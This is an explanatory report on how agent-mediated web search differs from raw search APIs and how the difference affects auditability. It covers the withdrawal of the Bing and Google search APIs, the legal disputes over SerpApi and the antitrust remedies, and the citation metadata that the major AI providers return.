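# Agent-Mediated Access in Place of Raw Data APIs: What It Does to Auditability

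## How does agent-mediated access differ from a raw data API?

Agent-mediated access supplies data to software developers through a language model. The developer sends a question, a provider-run tool fetches material and feeds it to the model, and the developer receives mainly the model's written answer, usually with citations. A raw data API, the older method, returns stored records or a ranked list of search results to the developer's own program, and no language model writes the reply. Both can draw on the same web pages, but they leave the developer with very different records of where an answer came from, and those records determine how far anyone outside the provider can check it.

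Web search shows the contrast most clearly, partly because Microsoft has offered both kinds of access. It retired its public Bing Search APIs in August 2025, and developers can now reach Bing results through tools for AI agents.

### From a search index to a tool call

An application programming interface, or API, is a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another, with a fixed format for the replies. A search API lets programs send queries to a search engine. The engine's crawler visits web pages and stores what it finds in an index, a database that lets the engine match queries to pages without rereading the web. For each query, the engine returns a ranked list of pages from the index. Each result typically includes a title, an address and a snippet, which is a short extract or description of the page.

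According to Microsoft's *Handling the web search response*, Bing's old interface returned at least a name, address, short description, ranking ID and the date Bing found the content for each web page. The reply also showed how Bing had changed the query. If a user typed "sialing dingy for sale", the developer got back that string, the corrected string that Bing had searched for instead, and a third string for forcing the original spelling.

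A language model generates text from patterns learned in training, so by itself it has no information about later events. *SourceBench* (2026), a benchmark of the web sources behind AI answers, gives this and models' tendency to produce plausible falsehoods as main reasons for attaching search to them. Grounding means supplying a model with retrieved text so that its answer is based on that text. It can fail, since a model can receive the right page and still write something the page doesn't support.

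The model cannot run a search itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how other software runs it instead. The input to the model includes a description of each available tool and the arguments it takes. When a search would help, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues, perhaps with another request, until it writes an answer.

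Much depends on whether the developer's program or the provider runs the tool. If the developer's program runs it, every query and result passes through that program, and the model receives only what the program sends back. If the provider runs it, the whole loop takes place on the provider's servers, and one request from the developer may trigger several searches before a reply arrives.

### One question, two routes

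Take the question of who runs PayPal. Enrique Lores became chief executive on 1 March 2026, so many older pages name someone else.

With a raw data API, the developer's program sends a query the developer chose, such as "PayPal CEO", and gets back a list of results. Nothing more happens until the program acts on them. It can drop old results, fetch the full pages behind the top few, search again, or show the list to a person without using a model. If it does use a model, the developer's code assembles the text that the model reads. *Using Bing Search to ground LLM responses*, a developer's blog post on baeke.info, describes an assistant of this type. Bing returned ten results by default, typically in under a second, and the program could pass the model either the snippets alone or the snippets plus the full text of the first three pages. Using only snippets made answers faster and cheaper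 but more generic, and the developer could see that trade-off and choose between the two options.

With agent-mediated access, the developer sends the question itself. Microsoft describes four steps after that: the agent writes search queries, the grounding tool submits them to Bing and retrieves results, the agent uses the results to write a response, and the agent cites its sources with links. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, recorded one such run with GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, using its own web search. They told the model that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. The model issued one query, limited to PayPal's site. It received 18 results, opened none of the pages and answered yes, citing an outdated article.

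The raw route would not have prevented that error by itself, because a stale snippet can mislead a model no matter whose program passes it on. The routes differ in who can fix the problem. In a controlled test by Walters and colleagues, the model gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the right page among search results, and none of the 50 when the researchers put the page directly into the prompt. The much smaller qwen3-8b improved less, from 16 errors in 49 claims to 8. A developer on the raw route can write code that puts the page directly into the prompt. On the mediated route, the developer can adjust instructions and settings, but the provider's loop determines what the model reads. The baeke.info post says the raw route gives "full control" and calls the mediated route "somewhat of a black box", but still recommends the mediated route for general use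 because the developer doesn't have to write search, scraping and caching code.

The distinction between agent-mediated access and a raw data API is not always clear. In the simplest mode of one of Microsoft's search tools, the model forwards the user's query directly instead of composing its own. In OpenAI's main interface, the model can answer from its training alone, without searching, depending on the prompt.

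### Where the Model Context Protocol fits

Mediation is distinct from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside data and software. Under the MCP specification, an application hosts one or more clients, and each client connects to a server that offers data, prompt templates or callable tools. The protocol fixes the form of the messages, but not what produces them or what the server returns.

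The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement of 28 July includes an example in which a client named "my-app" calls a tool named "search" with the argument "otters". A language model need not have written that query. The server could reply with ranked results or with database rows exactly as it stores them. If the developer's client saves each reply without loading a model, MCP is serving as a raw data API with a standard interface.

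MCP can also carry mediated access. A server's search tool may run its own model and return a finished summary. The provider may also operate the client. Anthropic's interface, for example, includes an MCP connector, and Anthropic's *Server tools* describes the connector's calls as following the same pattern as calls to provider-run search. How far a developer can check a product's answers therefore depends on who runs the model and what the server returns, not on whether the product supports MCP.

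### The evidence chain

The evidence chain consists of the six successive records between a question and a cited answer. The table shows who holds each one. The entries for the raw API apply when the developer passes the results to a model. Otherwise, the chain ends at the retrieved text.

| Record | Raw data API | Agent-mediated access |
|---|---|---|
| Queries issued | The developer writes and can log them | The provider holds them and often shows them |
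| Ranked results | The developer receives the list | The provider holds the list; the developer may see part of it |
| Text retrieved | The developer holds the snippets and any pages the program fetched | The provider holds it; what the developer sees varies by product |
| Text passed to the model after filtering | The developer's code assembles it | The provider's system assembles it; disclosure varies |
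| Answer | The developer holds it | Both hold it |
| Citations | The developer's program defines and stores them | The provider's system attaches them; both hold them |

These records are worth separating because each can go wrong on its own. In the PayPal run, the query already contained Alex Chriss's name, which biased the search towards pages about the wrong person. Only the record of queries shows this. The list of 18 results could be mistaken for plenty of evidence, but the model opened no page. Across models, Walters and colleagues found that under controlled retrieval, answers were out of date in 6.4% of the runs where the model opened no page (87 of 1,366), compared with 1.3% of those where it cited a page it had opened (8 of 632).

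The text retrieved by a search used to be nearly the same as the text passed to the model, but this is no longer true of the newer versions described in Anthropic's *Web search tool*. In these versions, the model writes and runs code that filters the search results before they reach its context window, the text it can take in at once. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* presents this as an improvement in performance, and it may well be one. However, a complete copy of every retrieved page would no longer show whether the model received the decisive paragraph.

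OpenAI notes that the system often retrieves more pages for an answer than the answer cites as support. A page that contradicts the answer may be retrieved but not cited.

Even with raw access, a developer sees the order of the results but not the reasons for it. For an early version of the Bing interface, Microsoft's *Web SourceType (Bing, Version 2)* lists some of the factors in the ranking algorithm, but not their weights: the content of a page, the number and quality of the sites that link to it, and its relevance to the query. A developer can log that a page came third, repeat the query a week later and compare the list with another engine's, but cannot reconstruct why the page ranked above the fourth or see what the index lacks. Ranking is opaque under both kinds of access, and mediated access also moves query writing and text selection into the provider's system.

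### Auditability and its three parts

Auditability is the degree to which someone other than the provider can reconstruct and test how a system produced an answer. It includes traceability, the developer's own grounding check, and independent evaluation. Each requires different things from the evidence chain, and an interface can support one well and another badly.

Traceability is the ability to follow a claim in an answer back to the text it came from. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu et al., 2026), a survey of 95 publications, uses the word mainly for links between a model's output and its training data. Those links are hard to establish because training turns documents into numerical weights that do not point back to them. Retrieved text is easier to trace because it reaches the model as text, which a system can log. Tracing a claim requires a record of the text retrieved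 and the text passed to the model, as well as citations precise enough to identify a passage.

Even a full set of records may not be enough for an audit. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that a log of queries, papers and executed code shows what an agent did, but not which source supports which claim. They want every key claim to link to specific evidence, and they propose four measures: provenance coverage (how many claims have such a link), provenance soundness (whether the linked evidence supports the claim), contradiction transparency (whether conflicts between sources stay visible) and audit effort (how much work the checking takes). Audit effort matters because people will rarely audit a trail that takes a day to follow.

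In a grounding check, the developer tests whether the cited text supports the claims in an answer. This is less demanding than tracing because it doesn't establish where the model got a claim. For example, in tests by Walters and colleagues, Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly without search, although the facts had changed after its training cutoff. Any of those answers would have passed a grounding check if Luna had cited a page that supported it. The check requires the answer, the citations and the cited text, ideally in a snapshot, which is a dated copy of the source from when the system produced the answer.

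Without the retrieved text, the checker has to collect the pages again. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to download every page cited in 112,000 responses from ten models with web search, and recovered 231,105 of 396,670 addresses (58.3%). The failures clustered on forums and question-and-answer sites, which often block automated visitors, so the missing pages were not a random sample. A developer using a raw data API runs into the same blocks. But the model did not read in full any page that the developer's program could not fetch, so the stored record still matches what the model received.

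In an independent evaluation, outside researchers test a system on many questions and compare it with others. Seeing the records is often not enough for this, because researchers need to hold one record fixed while they vary something else. Walters and colleagues could do so because they had raw results. For each of 223 facts, they froze a list of ten Brave Search results and gave it to seven model configurations with the same tools for searching and opening pages. Since every configuration started from the same results, the differences in reading behaviour came from the models and not from the search engine. The share of runs in which the model opened no page ranged from 2.6% to 76.0% across configurations.

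Seo and colleagues could examine only finished answers and their citations. They found that differences between providers explained 88–96% of the variance in citation quality, and took this as a sign that the providers' search infrastructure matters more than the capability of the individual model. They may be right, but models from one provider tend to share training methods as well as a search system, and Seo and colleagues write that the division of labour between search backend and model "remains opaque". To separate the two, someone would have to run one provider's model on another provider's search results.

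## Which raw search APIs were withdrawn, what replaced them, and why?

A researcher who wants to run one provider's model on another provider's search results needs a search engine that provides its raw results. Microsoft and Google, which dominate web indexing, both used to sell these to almost anyone with an account. Microsoft stopped in August 2025. Google no longer accepts new customers for its equivalent and will cut off the remaining ones on 1 January 2027. Microsoft now offers raw results again to selected companies, Google invites applications for a full-web product, and smaller search engines sell their results openly.

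### Microsoft retires the Bing Search APIs

Microsoft announced the retirement on 12 May 2025 and shut the service down on 11 August, 91 days later. PPC Land (2025) reported that the retirement covered the free tier and all the numbered paid tiers, and that Microsoft blocked new deployments immediately. Microsoft told customers by email and in a post on its website. The announcement surprised several developers, according to a Wired report excerpted on Slashdot, although the service had already fallen out of favour as Microsoft raised its fees and restricted its use. According to heise online's *Now AI agents are coming*, Microsoft raised the prices after building ChatGPT into Bing and justified the increases by pointing to better search results.

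In its notice, Microsoft encouraged customers to move to Grounding with Bing Search, a tool within its Azure service for AI agents. Developers who use it get a model's answer with links, but not the search results themselves. That may suit someone building a chatbot, but the marketing firms that used the old API to track search rankings need the full list of results to record, for example, which page came third for a query.

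The replacement also cost more. PPC Land compared its price of $35 per 1,000 transactions with three of the old tiers:

| Old Bing tier | Old price per 1,000 transactions | Increase to $35 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | $25 | 40% |
| S2 | $15 | 133% |
| S3 | $6 | 483% |

A million searches a month cost $6,000 at the S3 rate and would cost $35,000 through the grounding tool. PPC Land took the old prices from industry reports, so they may not match what every customer paid. The grounding tool also works only inside Microsoft's agent service, which charges its own fees. Those fees are all new costs for a rank tracker, though some replace existing costs for a developer who was already passing Bing results to a model.

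Okemwa's *Bing Search APIs to be "decommissioned completely"* cites Wired's report that DuckDuckGo, a search engine that relies on Bing, would keep its access after the deadline. Okemwa also writes that the "vast majority" of API customers would keep theirs. That is hard to reconcile with a notice covering both free and paid tiers, or with Okemwa's own conclusion that smaller developers would lose out. The excerpt on Slashdot mentions only "larger customers like DuckDuckGo". Most likely, Microsoft closed the standard tiers and left some large, separately negotiated contracts in place, though Okemwa does not describe DuckDuckGo's terms.

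### Google closes its JSON APIs in two steps

Google started withdrawing search APIs earlier. Its Programmable Search Engine lets website owners add a Google search box to their sites, and the Custom Search JSON API lets programs query such an engine and receive the results as structured text. A variant, the Custom Search Site Restricted JSON API, was for searching particular sites. Google stopped accepting new customers for this variant, then set 8 January 2025 as the day it would stop serving traffic. It directed customers to Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud product that it said would serve them better and generally cost less. The advantages it listed included summaries and multi-turn queries.

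In January 2026, Google announced in *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* that customers of the main API, the Custom Search JSON API, had until 1 January 2027 to move to an alternative. Those who search up to 50 domains can use Vertex AI Search. Those who need the whole web must contact Google to register interest in a "full web search solution" and to learn what it does and what it costs. Google also restricted new search engines to listed sites from the day of the notice, while existing engines could keep searching the entire web until the deadline. Website owners who only want a search box can keep a free one that covers up to 50 domains.

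Unlike Microsoft, Google presents the generative features of Vertex AI Search as additions to a basic site search, so a customer who moves there mainly loses breadth of coverage. The full-web product might return ranked results much like the old ones, but Google's notice does not describe its output. The Google case is therefore clear evidence that open, self-service access to raw results is ending, but weaker evidence that a language model is replacing it.

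Google sells agent-mediated access to the live web as grounding for its Gemini models. Brave's *Alternatives to the Google Search API* (2026) lists the price as $14 per 1,000 searches on Gemini 3 and $35 per 1,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 and earlier models. On Gemini 3, Google bills for each search the model runs, so a single question can lead to several charges. heise online's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers* puts the price of Google's earlier paid API at around $5 per 1,000 requests and notes that the new full-web product has no public price.

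Brave's page is a useful record of Google's search products in late 2026, though Brave runs a competing search engine and wrote the page to win over Google's customers. Google had closed the JSON API to new customers. It had also renamed Vertex AI Search "Agent Search" and moved it into its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, although its migration page still used the old name in August. Customers who wanted to search the full web still had to go through the form. Brave calls the product offered through the form a "future solution", whereas Google describes it in its notice as available to those who need the entire index. In early December, existing customers had less than four weeks left on the JSON API.

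According to heise online, the change mainly affects niche search engines, educational institutions and non-profit organisations, along with the many WordPress and Drupal add-ons built on Google's service. The news site suggests Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, as a partial alternative, but warns that the open alternatives are less up to date and less complete than Google's index.

### Web IQ brings raw results back for some

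On 2 June 2026, less than ten months after closing the Bing APIs, Microsoft launched Web IQ, which it calls a search engine for AI systems. A developer's program sends a query, and Microsoft returns a structured file of titles, URLs, snippets, timestamps and information about each item's source. No language model writes the reply, and the developer can pass the file to any company's model. Web IQ is therefore a raw data API by the definition used here, and Microsoft promotes it as one, promising developers "full control over how results are used".

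Web IQ selects text more actively than the old API did. According to Microsoft's launch announcement, the system interprets the query, runs several retrievals in parallel, then merges and filters the results. One model converts text into lists of numbers that are close together for passages with similar meanings, and the system uses these to find the passages closest to the query. Other models rank those passages and select among them. The developer receives the chosen passages and "structured evidence objects", because Microsoft reasons that whole documents are often a poor way to give models the information they need.

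Retrieved passages are much better for an auditor than a finished answer, because the developer holds the text and decides what the model reads. But Microsoft's models have already discarded most of each page. If they discarded a caveat that changes a passage's meaning, the developer would have to fetch the page to find it. Bing's old snippets also left out most of the page, although few people would have mistaken a two-line snippet for everything relevant on it. According to PPC Land (2026), the choice of passage also determines whether a publisher's content can contribute to an answer at all.

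Microsoft's performance figures are favourable but hard to check. Microsoft reports that 95% of requests finish in under 165 milliseconds, nearly 2.5 times as fast as the next best service. It measured this from machines in five data centres, with ten results of up to 10,000 characters each, and used unique queries so that no service could answer from a stored copy. It also reports higher "grounding satisfaction", its own measure of whether the evidence is complete, fresh and authoritative, on 3,000 queries sampled from production traffic. Microsoft labels the other services only as Competitors A to G in its charts, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison. Queries from Microsoft's own traffic could also favour its index, which it has spent years tuning for that traffic.

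Few developers can try Web IQ because Microsoft limits access to "select enterprise customers" and gives priority to organisations that work with its account teams and run AI products at scale. A university group that wants to audit search-based answers could request access, but it doesn't fit that description. Microsoft also says that Grounding with Bing remains available "for existing customers", which leaves unclear whether new customers can still sign up.

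### Is raw access vanishing or being reserved?

Brave sells raw results to anyone with a credit card. Its Search plan costs $5 per 1,000 queries and draws on Brave's own index of more than 40 billion pages. A program can retrieve up to 200 results per query, compared with 100 from Google's old API, and the response shows how Brave altered the query, as Bing's used to. Brave also sells extracted passages to developers who run their own model and finished answers to those who don't. It makes money from agent-mediated access while still offering raw access, so one business can sell both.

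The position in early December 2026 looks like this:

| Product | What the developer receives | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Search APIs | Ranked results | Closed, apart from reported exceptions such as DuckDuckGo |
| Grounding with Bing Search | A model's answer with citations | Existing customers, and possibly new ones |
| Web IQ | Ranked passages with sources and dates | Selected enterprise customers |
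| Google Custom Search JSON API | Ranked results | Existing customers, until 1 January 2027 |
| Vertex AI Search (Agent Search) | Search over chosen sites, with optional summaries | Google Cloud customers |
| Google's full-web product | Not described in Google's notice | Applicants |
| Gemini grounding | A model's answer with citations | Any paying developer |
| Brave Search API | Ranked results, passages or answers | Any paying developer |

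Developers are losing self-service access to raw results from Google and Bing, though both companies have kept or created some route for customers they choose. Researchers can still run controlled tests on Brave results, as Walters and colleagues did. But a list from Brave can't show what Bing returned to Microsoft's agent for the same question, because the two indexes and their rankings differ. Most researchers can't realistically build another index of comparable size. An interviewee in The AI Economy's *Microsoft Rebuilt Search for a Customer That Can't Click* describes Microsoft as "one of a very small number of companies" that have invested in one.

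Both withdrawals concern web search, so they aren't evidence that providers of maps, financial data or social media are making the same change. The nearest documented case is Reddit, which has an agreement with Google over its content and has sued companies it accuses of taking that content without permission. Reddit is deciding who gets its data rather than replacing the data with a model's answers.

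### The reasons providers give

Microsoft gave no reason in its retirement notice. A year later, with Web IQ, it published its fullest argument about what AI systems need. An agent may search many times during a single task, whereas a person runs one search and reads the results. The delays add up, and developers pay for any unnecessary text the model processes. A service that quickly returns short, relevant passages is therefore more useful to an agent than one that returns a list of links.

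This is a good argument for building Web IQ, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft closed the older API before Web IQ existed, or why it sent customers to a product that doesn't give them the results. An agent run by the developer needs the evidence as much as one run by Microsoft. Web IQ shows that Microsoft can serve agents while giving developers the data.

Google said it was "simplifying and modernizing our offerings" so that customers could choose the right tool. Some consolidation is plausible, since Google had several overlapping search products. But a simpler range could still include a self-service list of web results, which many customers had been buying.

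Concern for publishers is a more substantial reason. A search engine that sells its results as data has little control over what buyers do with the text. Microsoft emphasises that Web IQ respects publishers' crawler instructions and other controls, and that it combines the open web with licensed sources. A provider can supervise a few large customers under contract far more easily than thousands of anonymous accounts. Such supervision also helps prevent copying, since a rival that can send unlimited queries can reproduce part of an index it did not pay to build.

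The commercial motives are easier to infer. Microsoft's replacement costs up to nearly six times as much per search as the API it replaced, and it ties the customer to Azure. Google's main replacement runs on Google Cloud. Brave estimates that higher-volume use of it starts at roughly $6,000 a month, though it concedes that searching a customer's own indexed data can cost as little as $1.50 per 1,000 queries, which is less than Brave charges. Microsoft declined to tell Wired whether it closed the Bing API partly to cut costs.

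Both explanations fit the selective access, because the customers a company can supervise to prevent misuse are often the ones that pay the most. A purely protective motive would be more plausible if vetted small users, such as researchers, could get raw results at modest prices, but neither Microsoft's eligibility rules nor Google's notice offers this. Concern for publishers may still have influenced the decisions, but there is little evidence that publishers demanded the closures, whereas the prices and the ties to each company's cloud are documented. Google has had two chances in court to set out what its content partners require.

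### Google's suit against SerpApi

Developers who can't buy Google's search results from Google can buy them from companies that scrape them, such as SerpApi, whose software sends automated queries to the public search page and copies the response. Google sued SerpApi in a California federal court in December 2025 and, as MediaPost's *Data Scraper Urges Judge To Throw Out Google Lawsuit* reports, called its business model "parasitic". Google estimated that SerpApi was sending it hundreds of millions of artificial search requests a day. SerpApi replied that Google had built its own search engine by scraping the public internet with bots.

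Google based the suit on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The measure here is SearchGuard, which Google introduced in January 2025 to keep scrapers out. To win, Google has to show that SearchGuard protects copyrighted material and that the copyright owners authorised Google to protect it this way. The second requirement matters for the wider question of motive because it depends on whether publishers asked Google to keep machines away from their work.

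In July 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's complaint against SerpApi. According to Search Engine Journal's *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*, the judge held that getting past a block on search results that contain no copyrighted content doesn't count as circumvention under the DMCA. Google could amend only the narrow part of its case about copyrighted material, such as images in the information panels that appear with results.

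*Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google added licensing terms to its suit in a new version filed in August. SerpApi, the opposing party, describes those terms in detail in its 24 August motion against the new version (SerpApi, 2026). Google relied on its own privacy policy and on agreements with Reddit, an unnamed licensing partner and an unnamed content provider. It alleged that the licensing partner required it to protect content against "unauthorized third-party access", and that the content provider required it to prevent third-party downloads.

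SerpApi mainly objected that Google had paraphrased the contracts without producing them. It argued that a duty to prevent unauthorised access might mean protecting Google's internal servers from hackers, since anyone can open a public results page without a password, and that a ban on downloads might only stop Google from reselling the content or adding a download button. It also argued that Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts, and that Google had not shown that they had authorised anything. SerpApi pointed out that one of Google's two example photographs, a 1921 picture of the baseball player Babe Ruth, is in the public domain.

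The judge dismissed Google's amended complaint against SerpApi in November because it had not alleged enough facts. Google had until 30 November to file a third version, or the court would dismiss the case for good. It is unclear whether Google did so. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, stresses that the ruling does not make SerpApi's scraping lawful. Discovery, when each side must hand over internal documents, remains on hold while the court considers whether the complaint is adequate.

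Google may have contracts that require it to keep scrapers out, but it has twice failed to describe them in enough detail to satisfy a judge, so its claim to be acting on publishers' behalf remains unproven.

The rulings also affect what outsiders may collect. The July order excluded results without copyrighted content from Google's DMCA claim, and SerpApi's motion describes links as the "vast bulk" of Google's search results. Scraping is still not a safe substitute for an API. Google's terms of service forbid it, as Brave notes, and scrapers break whenever Google changes its page layout. Schwartz observes that Google also seems to be stopping many scrapers by other means, whatever happens in court.

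A second court has been more receptive to the DMCA theory. Reddit sued SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity in New York for allegedly scraping its content. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court treated SearchGuard as an access control and let Reddit pursue its claim that SerpApi trafficked in tools for getting around it. The court dismissed a separate claim under the part of the Act that covers restrictions on what people do with content once they have it, because SearchGuard doesn't restrict that. Companies that buy scraped Google results, and researchers who use them in audits, therefore rely on a supplier whose legal position is unsettled.

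### Court-ordered access to Google's search data

The US antitrust case against Google could lead to a different kind of raw access. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google illegally maintains a monopoly in general search and search text advertising. A decision on remedies followed in September 2025 and a final judgment in December (Sharma, 2026, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*). The ruling makes a competitive motive for closing the JSON API more credible, though it does not prove one, because raw results help other companies build search products and Google has an unlawfully maintained position to protect. Google gave notice of the closure the month after the final judgment, but no public evidence connects the two. heise online suggested that the closure might itself raise antitrust questions in Europe, since EU law classes Google's parent company as a gatekeeper.

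The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to disclose information about its search index, share certain user data, and syndicate its search results and search text ads to other companies for use in their own services. The court rejected harsher proposals, including a forced sale of the Chrome browser. According to FindLaw, the index data includes a list of pages Google has crawled, the dates when it added or updated them, and its spam scores. Google must release this data once. It must also share some data on how people interact with search results, with privacy safeguards and a cap on the number of releases.

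Each of these remedies would give an auditor different evidence. A list of crawled pages could show that Google had crawled a page that an answer omitted, but not where the page ranked for a particular query. Syndicated results would show the ranking, so they are the closest to the service Google is closing. A one-time release of the index would also go out of date quickly, making it less useful for checking answers about recent events.

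This data would go to "qualified competitors", companies that meet the judgment's conditions, and not directly to auditors. The two sides disputed how broad that group should be and what its members could do. Google (2025) argued in its brief that letting competitors sell or share the index and user data would defeat the purpose of the remedy and endanger users' privacy and security. It also opposed letting them use syndicated results for other purposes. The privacy argument is strongest for data about users' behaviour, since search histories can identify people. It is weaker for a list of public web pages, where copying seems the more relevant concern.

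The judgment also created a Technical Committee of independent experts to help the plaintiffs enforce it, but the committee's job does not include checking whether AI answers match their sources. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) reported in April that both sides had appealed but that work to set up the committee was continuing. The plaintiffs filed their first compliance report, the Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), on 4 May.

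The dispute over implementation continued into the autumn. Google complained to the trial court that federal and state enforcers were demanding measures beyond the remedies order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the appeals court to give the case priority and hear oral arguments as soon as 9 December 2026. Even on that timetable, the old JSON API would probably close before the appeals court decides whether Google must supply its results to competitors.

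## What evidence do the mediated interfaces return?

Developers who move from a raw search API to a mediated interface keep part of the evidence chain, and how much depends on the provider. According to their documentation in early December 2026, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all return an answer with links and normally let the developer see the search queries. OpenAI and Anthropic can also list pages that the system retrieved but didn't cite in the answer. None of the four gives the developer a readable copy of the web search results that the model worked from.

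The retired Bing API gave developers' programs the text of search results in order and in plain form. Microsoft's *Use and Display requirements of Bing Search APIs, with your LLM* let developers put the title, address and snippet of the top ten results into a model's prompt, though Microsoft limited what they could do with that text afterwards.

### Microsoft shows the query and the links

Developers use Grounding with Bing Search through an agent they set up in Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications. According to Microsoft's *Grounding agents with Bing Search tools*, the developer can see the query the model sends to Bing, and the record of the run shows how many times the model called the tool. The reply includes links to the websites used for the answer and to the Bing search.

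Bing sends its results to the customer's own deployment of the model, but the developer, who pays for that model and writes its instructions, can't read the results. Microsoft states that developers and end users have no access to the raw content, and repeats in its list of known issues that the tools don't return their output to either group.

Microsoft's *Web search tool* covers a newer tool built on the same Bing service, which Microsoft now recommends as the starting point. The tool returns each link as a `url_citation`, which holds an address and two numbers marking the part of the answer the link belongs to. In the sample, the only citation covers the whole 43-character answer, from position 0 to position 43. The citation doesn't mark which part of the linked page supports the answer, so a developer who cites a 40-page report this way has to search the report for the passage. The sample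 reply contains neither a query nor a list of results, although Microsoft may have shortened it for the documentation.

The link to the Bing search can't reliably recover the missing results, partly because it leaves out most of the search settings. Microsoft tells developers to build the link from Bing's public search address and the text of the query. The agent's search can also specify the number of results (5 by default and 50 at most), the national market, the language, and how recently Bing discovered the page. One of Microsoft's sample requests specifies seven results for the US market from the past seven days. Someone who opens the link in Berlin three months later gets a search without those limits, and Bing may adapt it to a German reader.

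Restoring the settings by hand would not solve the problem, because "the past seven days" now means a different week and Bing's index has since changed. The public results page is also designed for people, and Microsoft doesn't document how much text from each result the tool passes to the model. Microsoft also warns that the model might not use everything the tool returns and may call the tool again after evaluating the first results. The link is good evidence of what the agent searched for and can help a person find relevant pages, but it can't show that a particular page was in the results when the model answered, or what the page contained.

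### Google links each sentence to a source

Google returns its evidence for a grounded Gemini answer in an object named `groundingMetadata`. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* includes a complete example, which Gemini 2.0 Flash produced on 19 May 2025 in reply to a question about the weekend weather in Chicago. It has three main parts:

- `webSearchQueries` lists the searches. Here there was one, "weather in Chicago this weekend".
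- `groundingChunks` lists the sources. The first is a Google search for the weather in Chicago, and the second is weatherbug.com.
- `groundingSupports` connects the two to the answer. Each entry contains a stretch of the answer, the numbers of the sources that support it, and a confidence score for each source.

The answer has three sentences, with the following support:

| Sentence in the answer | Source | Confidence score |
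|---|---|---|
| The weekend will be partly cloudy | None | None |
| Temperatures for Saturday and Sunday | Google weather search | 0.87 |
| Slight chance of rain on both days | Google weather search | 0.65 |
| Slight chance of rain on both days | weatherbug.com | 0.63 |

This structure is more useful than a list of links at the end of an answer because a developer can see that the first sentence has no source and that the forecast of rain has weaker support than the temperatures. However, the main source is a search page that always shows the current forecast, so a reader who opens it today can't check what Google predicted for that weekend in May 2025.

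Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata*, the reference for these fields, states that the list of scores is empty for Gemini 2.5 and later and that developers should ignore it. The Chicago example still shows scores because it comes from an older model. The reference defines a score as a number from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning greater confidence that the source supports the claim. It doesn't explain how Google calculated the scores, so a high score was never proof of support, but a developer with thousands of answers could have used them to decide which claims a person should check first.

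Google Cloud measures the positions in `groundingSupports` in bytes, not characters. The temperature sentence in the Chicago answer has 121 characters but takes up 129 bytes, because each of its eight degree signs takes two bytes. A program that counts characters will attach sources to slightly wrong stretches of text, and the error grows through the answer. The metadata in the published example also puts the temperature sentence at byte 85, although it starts at byte 60 of the printed answer. Google probably cut some words from the first sentence when it prepared the example, which would also explain a stray comma there. Each entry repeats the supported text in full, so matching that text is safer than relying on the positions.

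For a web source, Google returns an address, a title and a domain, but no text from the page. It also doesn't separately list pages that Gemini retrieved but didn't use. Google Cloud describes the chunks both as the retrieved sources and as evidence that supports a claim, so it's unclear whether an unused page would appear among them. If Gemini found a page that contradicted its answer, the developer might not find out. Google Cloud sometimes returns no metadata at all, for example when the sources weren't relevant enough, and a program should then treat the answer as ungrounded.

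### Google's redirect links

The addresses that Google returns don't always show where a source is. In *Feature Request*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, a developer reports that the address field contains a link to a Google server, which redirects the visitor to the real page. The title field contained only the name of the site, so two articles from one news site could have the same title and two uninformative links.

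A person who clicks on such a link will hardly notice the difference, but a program can't read the destination from it. The developer says this prevents or complicates tasks such as checking that links work, recognising duplicates, blocking unwanted sources, and archiving sources for compliance audits. One other developer replied in support. Two people are weak evidence of how many developers mind, but anyone can check the complaint by looking at a response.

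Google has met part of the request. Its reference now includes a `domain` field, which Google suggests using to filter out low-quality sources. The field can identify a site to block, but it can't distinguish between two articles on that site. The reference still has no separate field for the original address. It describes the existing address field as the location of the page that contains the evidence, which could mean either a direct link or a redirect.

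The examples in Google Cloud's guide don't make clear whether a web search returns the original addresses of its sources. For image searches, Google states that it returns sources as redirect URLs, along with fields for the landing page and the image. In the Chicago response, Google replaced the weatherbug.com address with dots, and the title is just the site's name, as the developer complained. A later example with Gemini 3.1 Pro lists full addresses on Wikipedia and other sites, but it is poor evidence about the field itself because the accompanying code wouldn't print the metadata as the formatted bibliography shown. Developers can't count on receiving original addresses from a web search. To obtain one, they have to follow the redirect and record where it leads, preferably soon after the answer arrives, while the redirect and the page still work.

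### OpenAI lists more sources than it cites

OpenAI's response contains a message, with the answer and its citations, and a record of each step the search tool took. In its current guide, which uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its examples, OpenAI describes three kinds of step: a search, the opening of a page, and a search for a word or phrase within a page. Only reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, can take the last two.

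This record lets a developer tell pages that only appeared in the results from pages the model opened. In the PayPal run described earlier, for example, the model opened none of the pages it found. Neither Microsoft nor Google documents an equivalent for its search tool.

OpenAI also separates cited sources from consulted sources. A `url_citation` contains the address and title of a cited page, plus the citation's position in the answer. The `sources` field lists every address the model consulted, but developers get this list only if they request it. The older Chat Completions interface doesn't provide the list at all, so applications that still use that interface may be recording only the citations.

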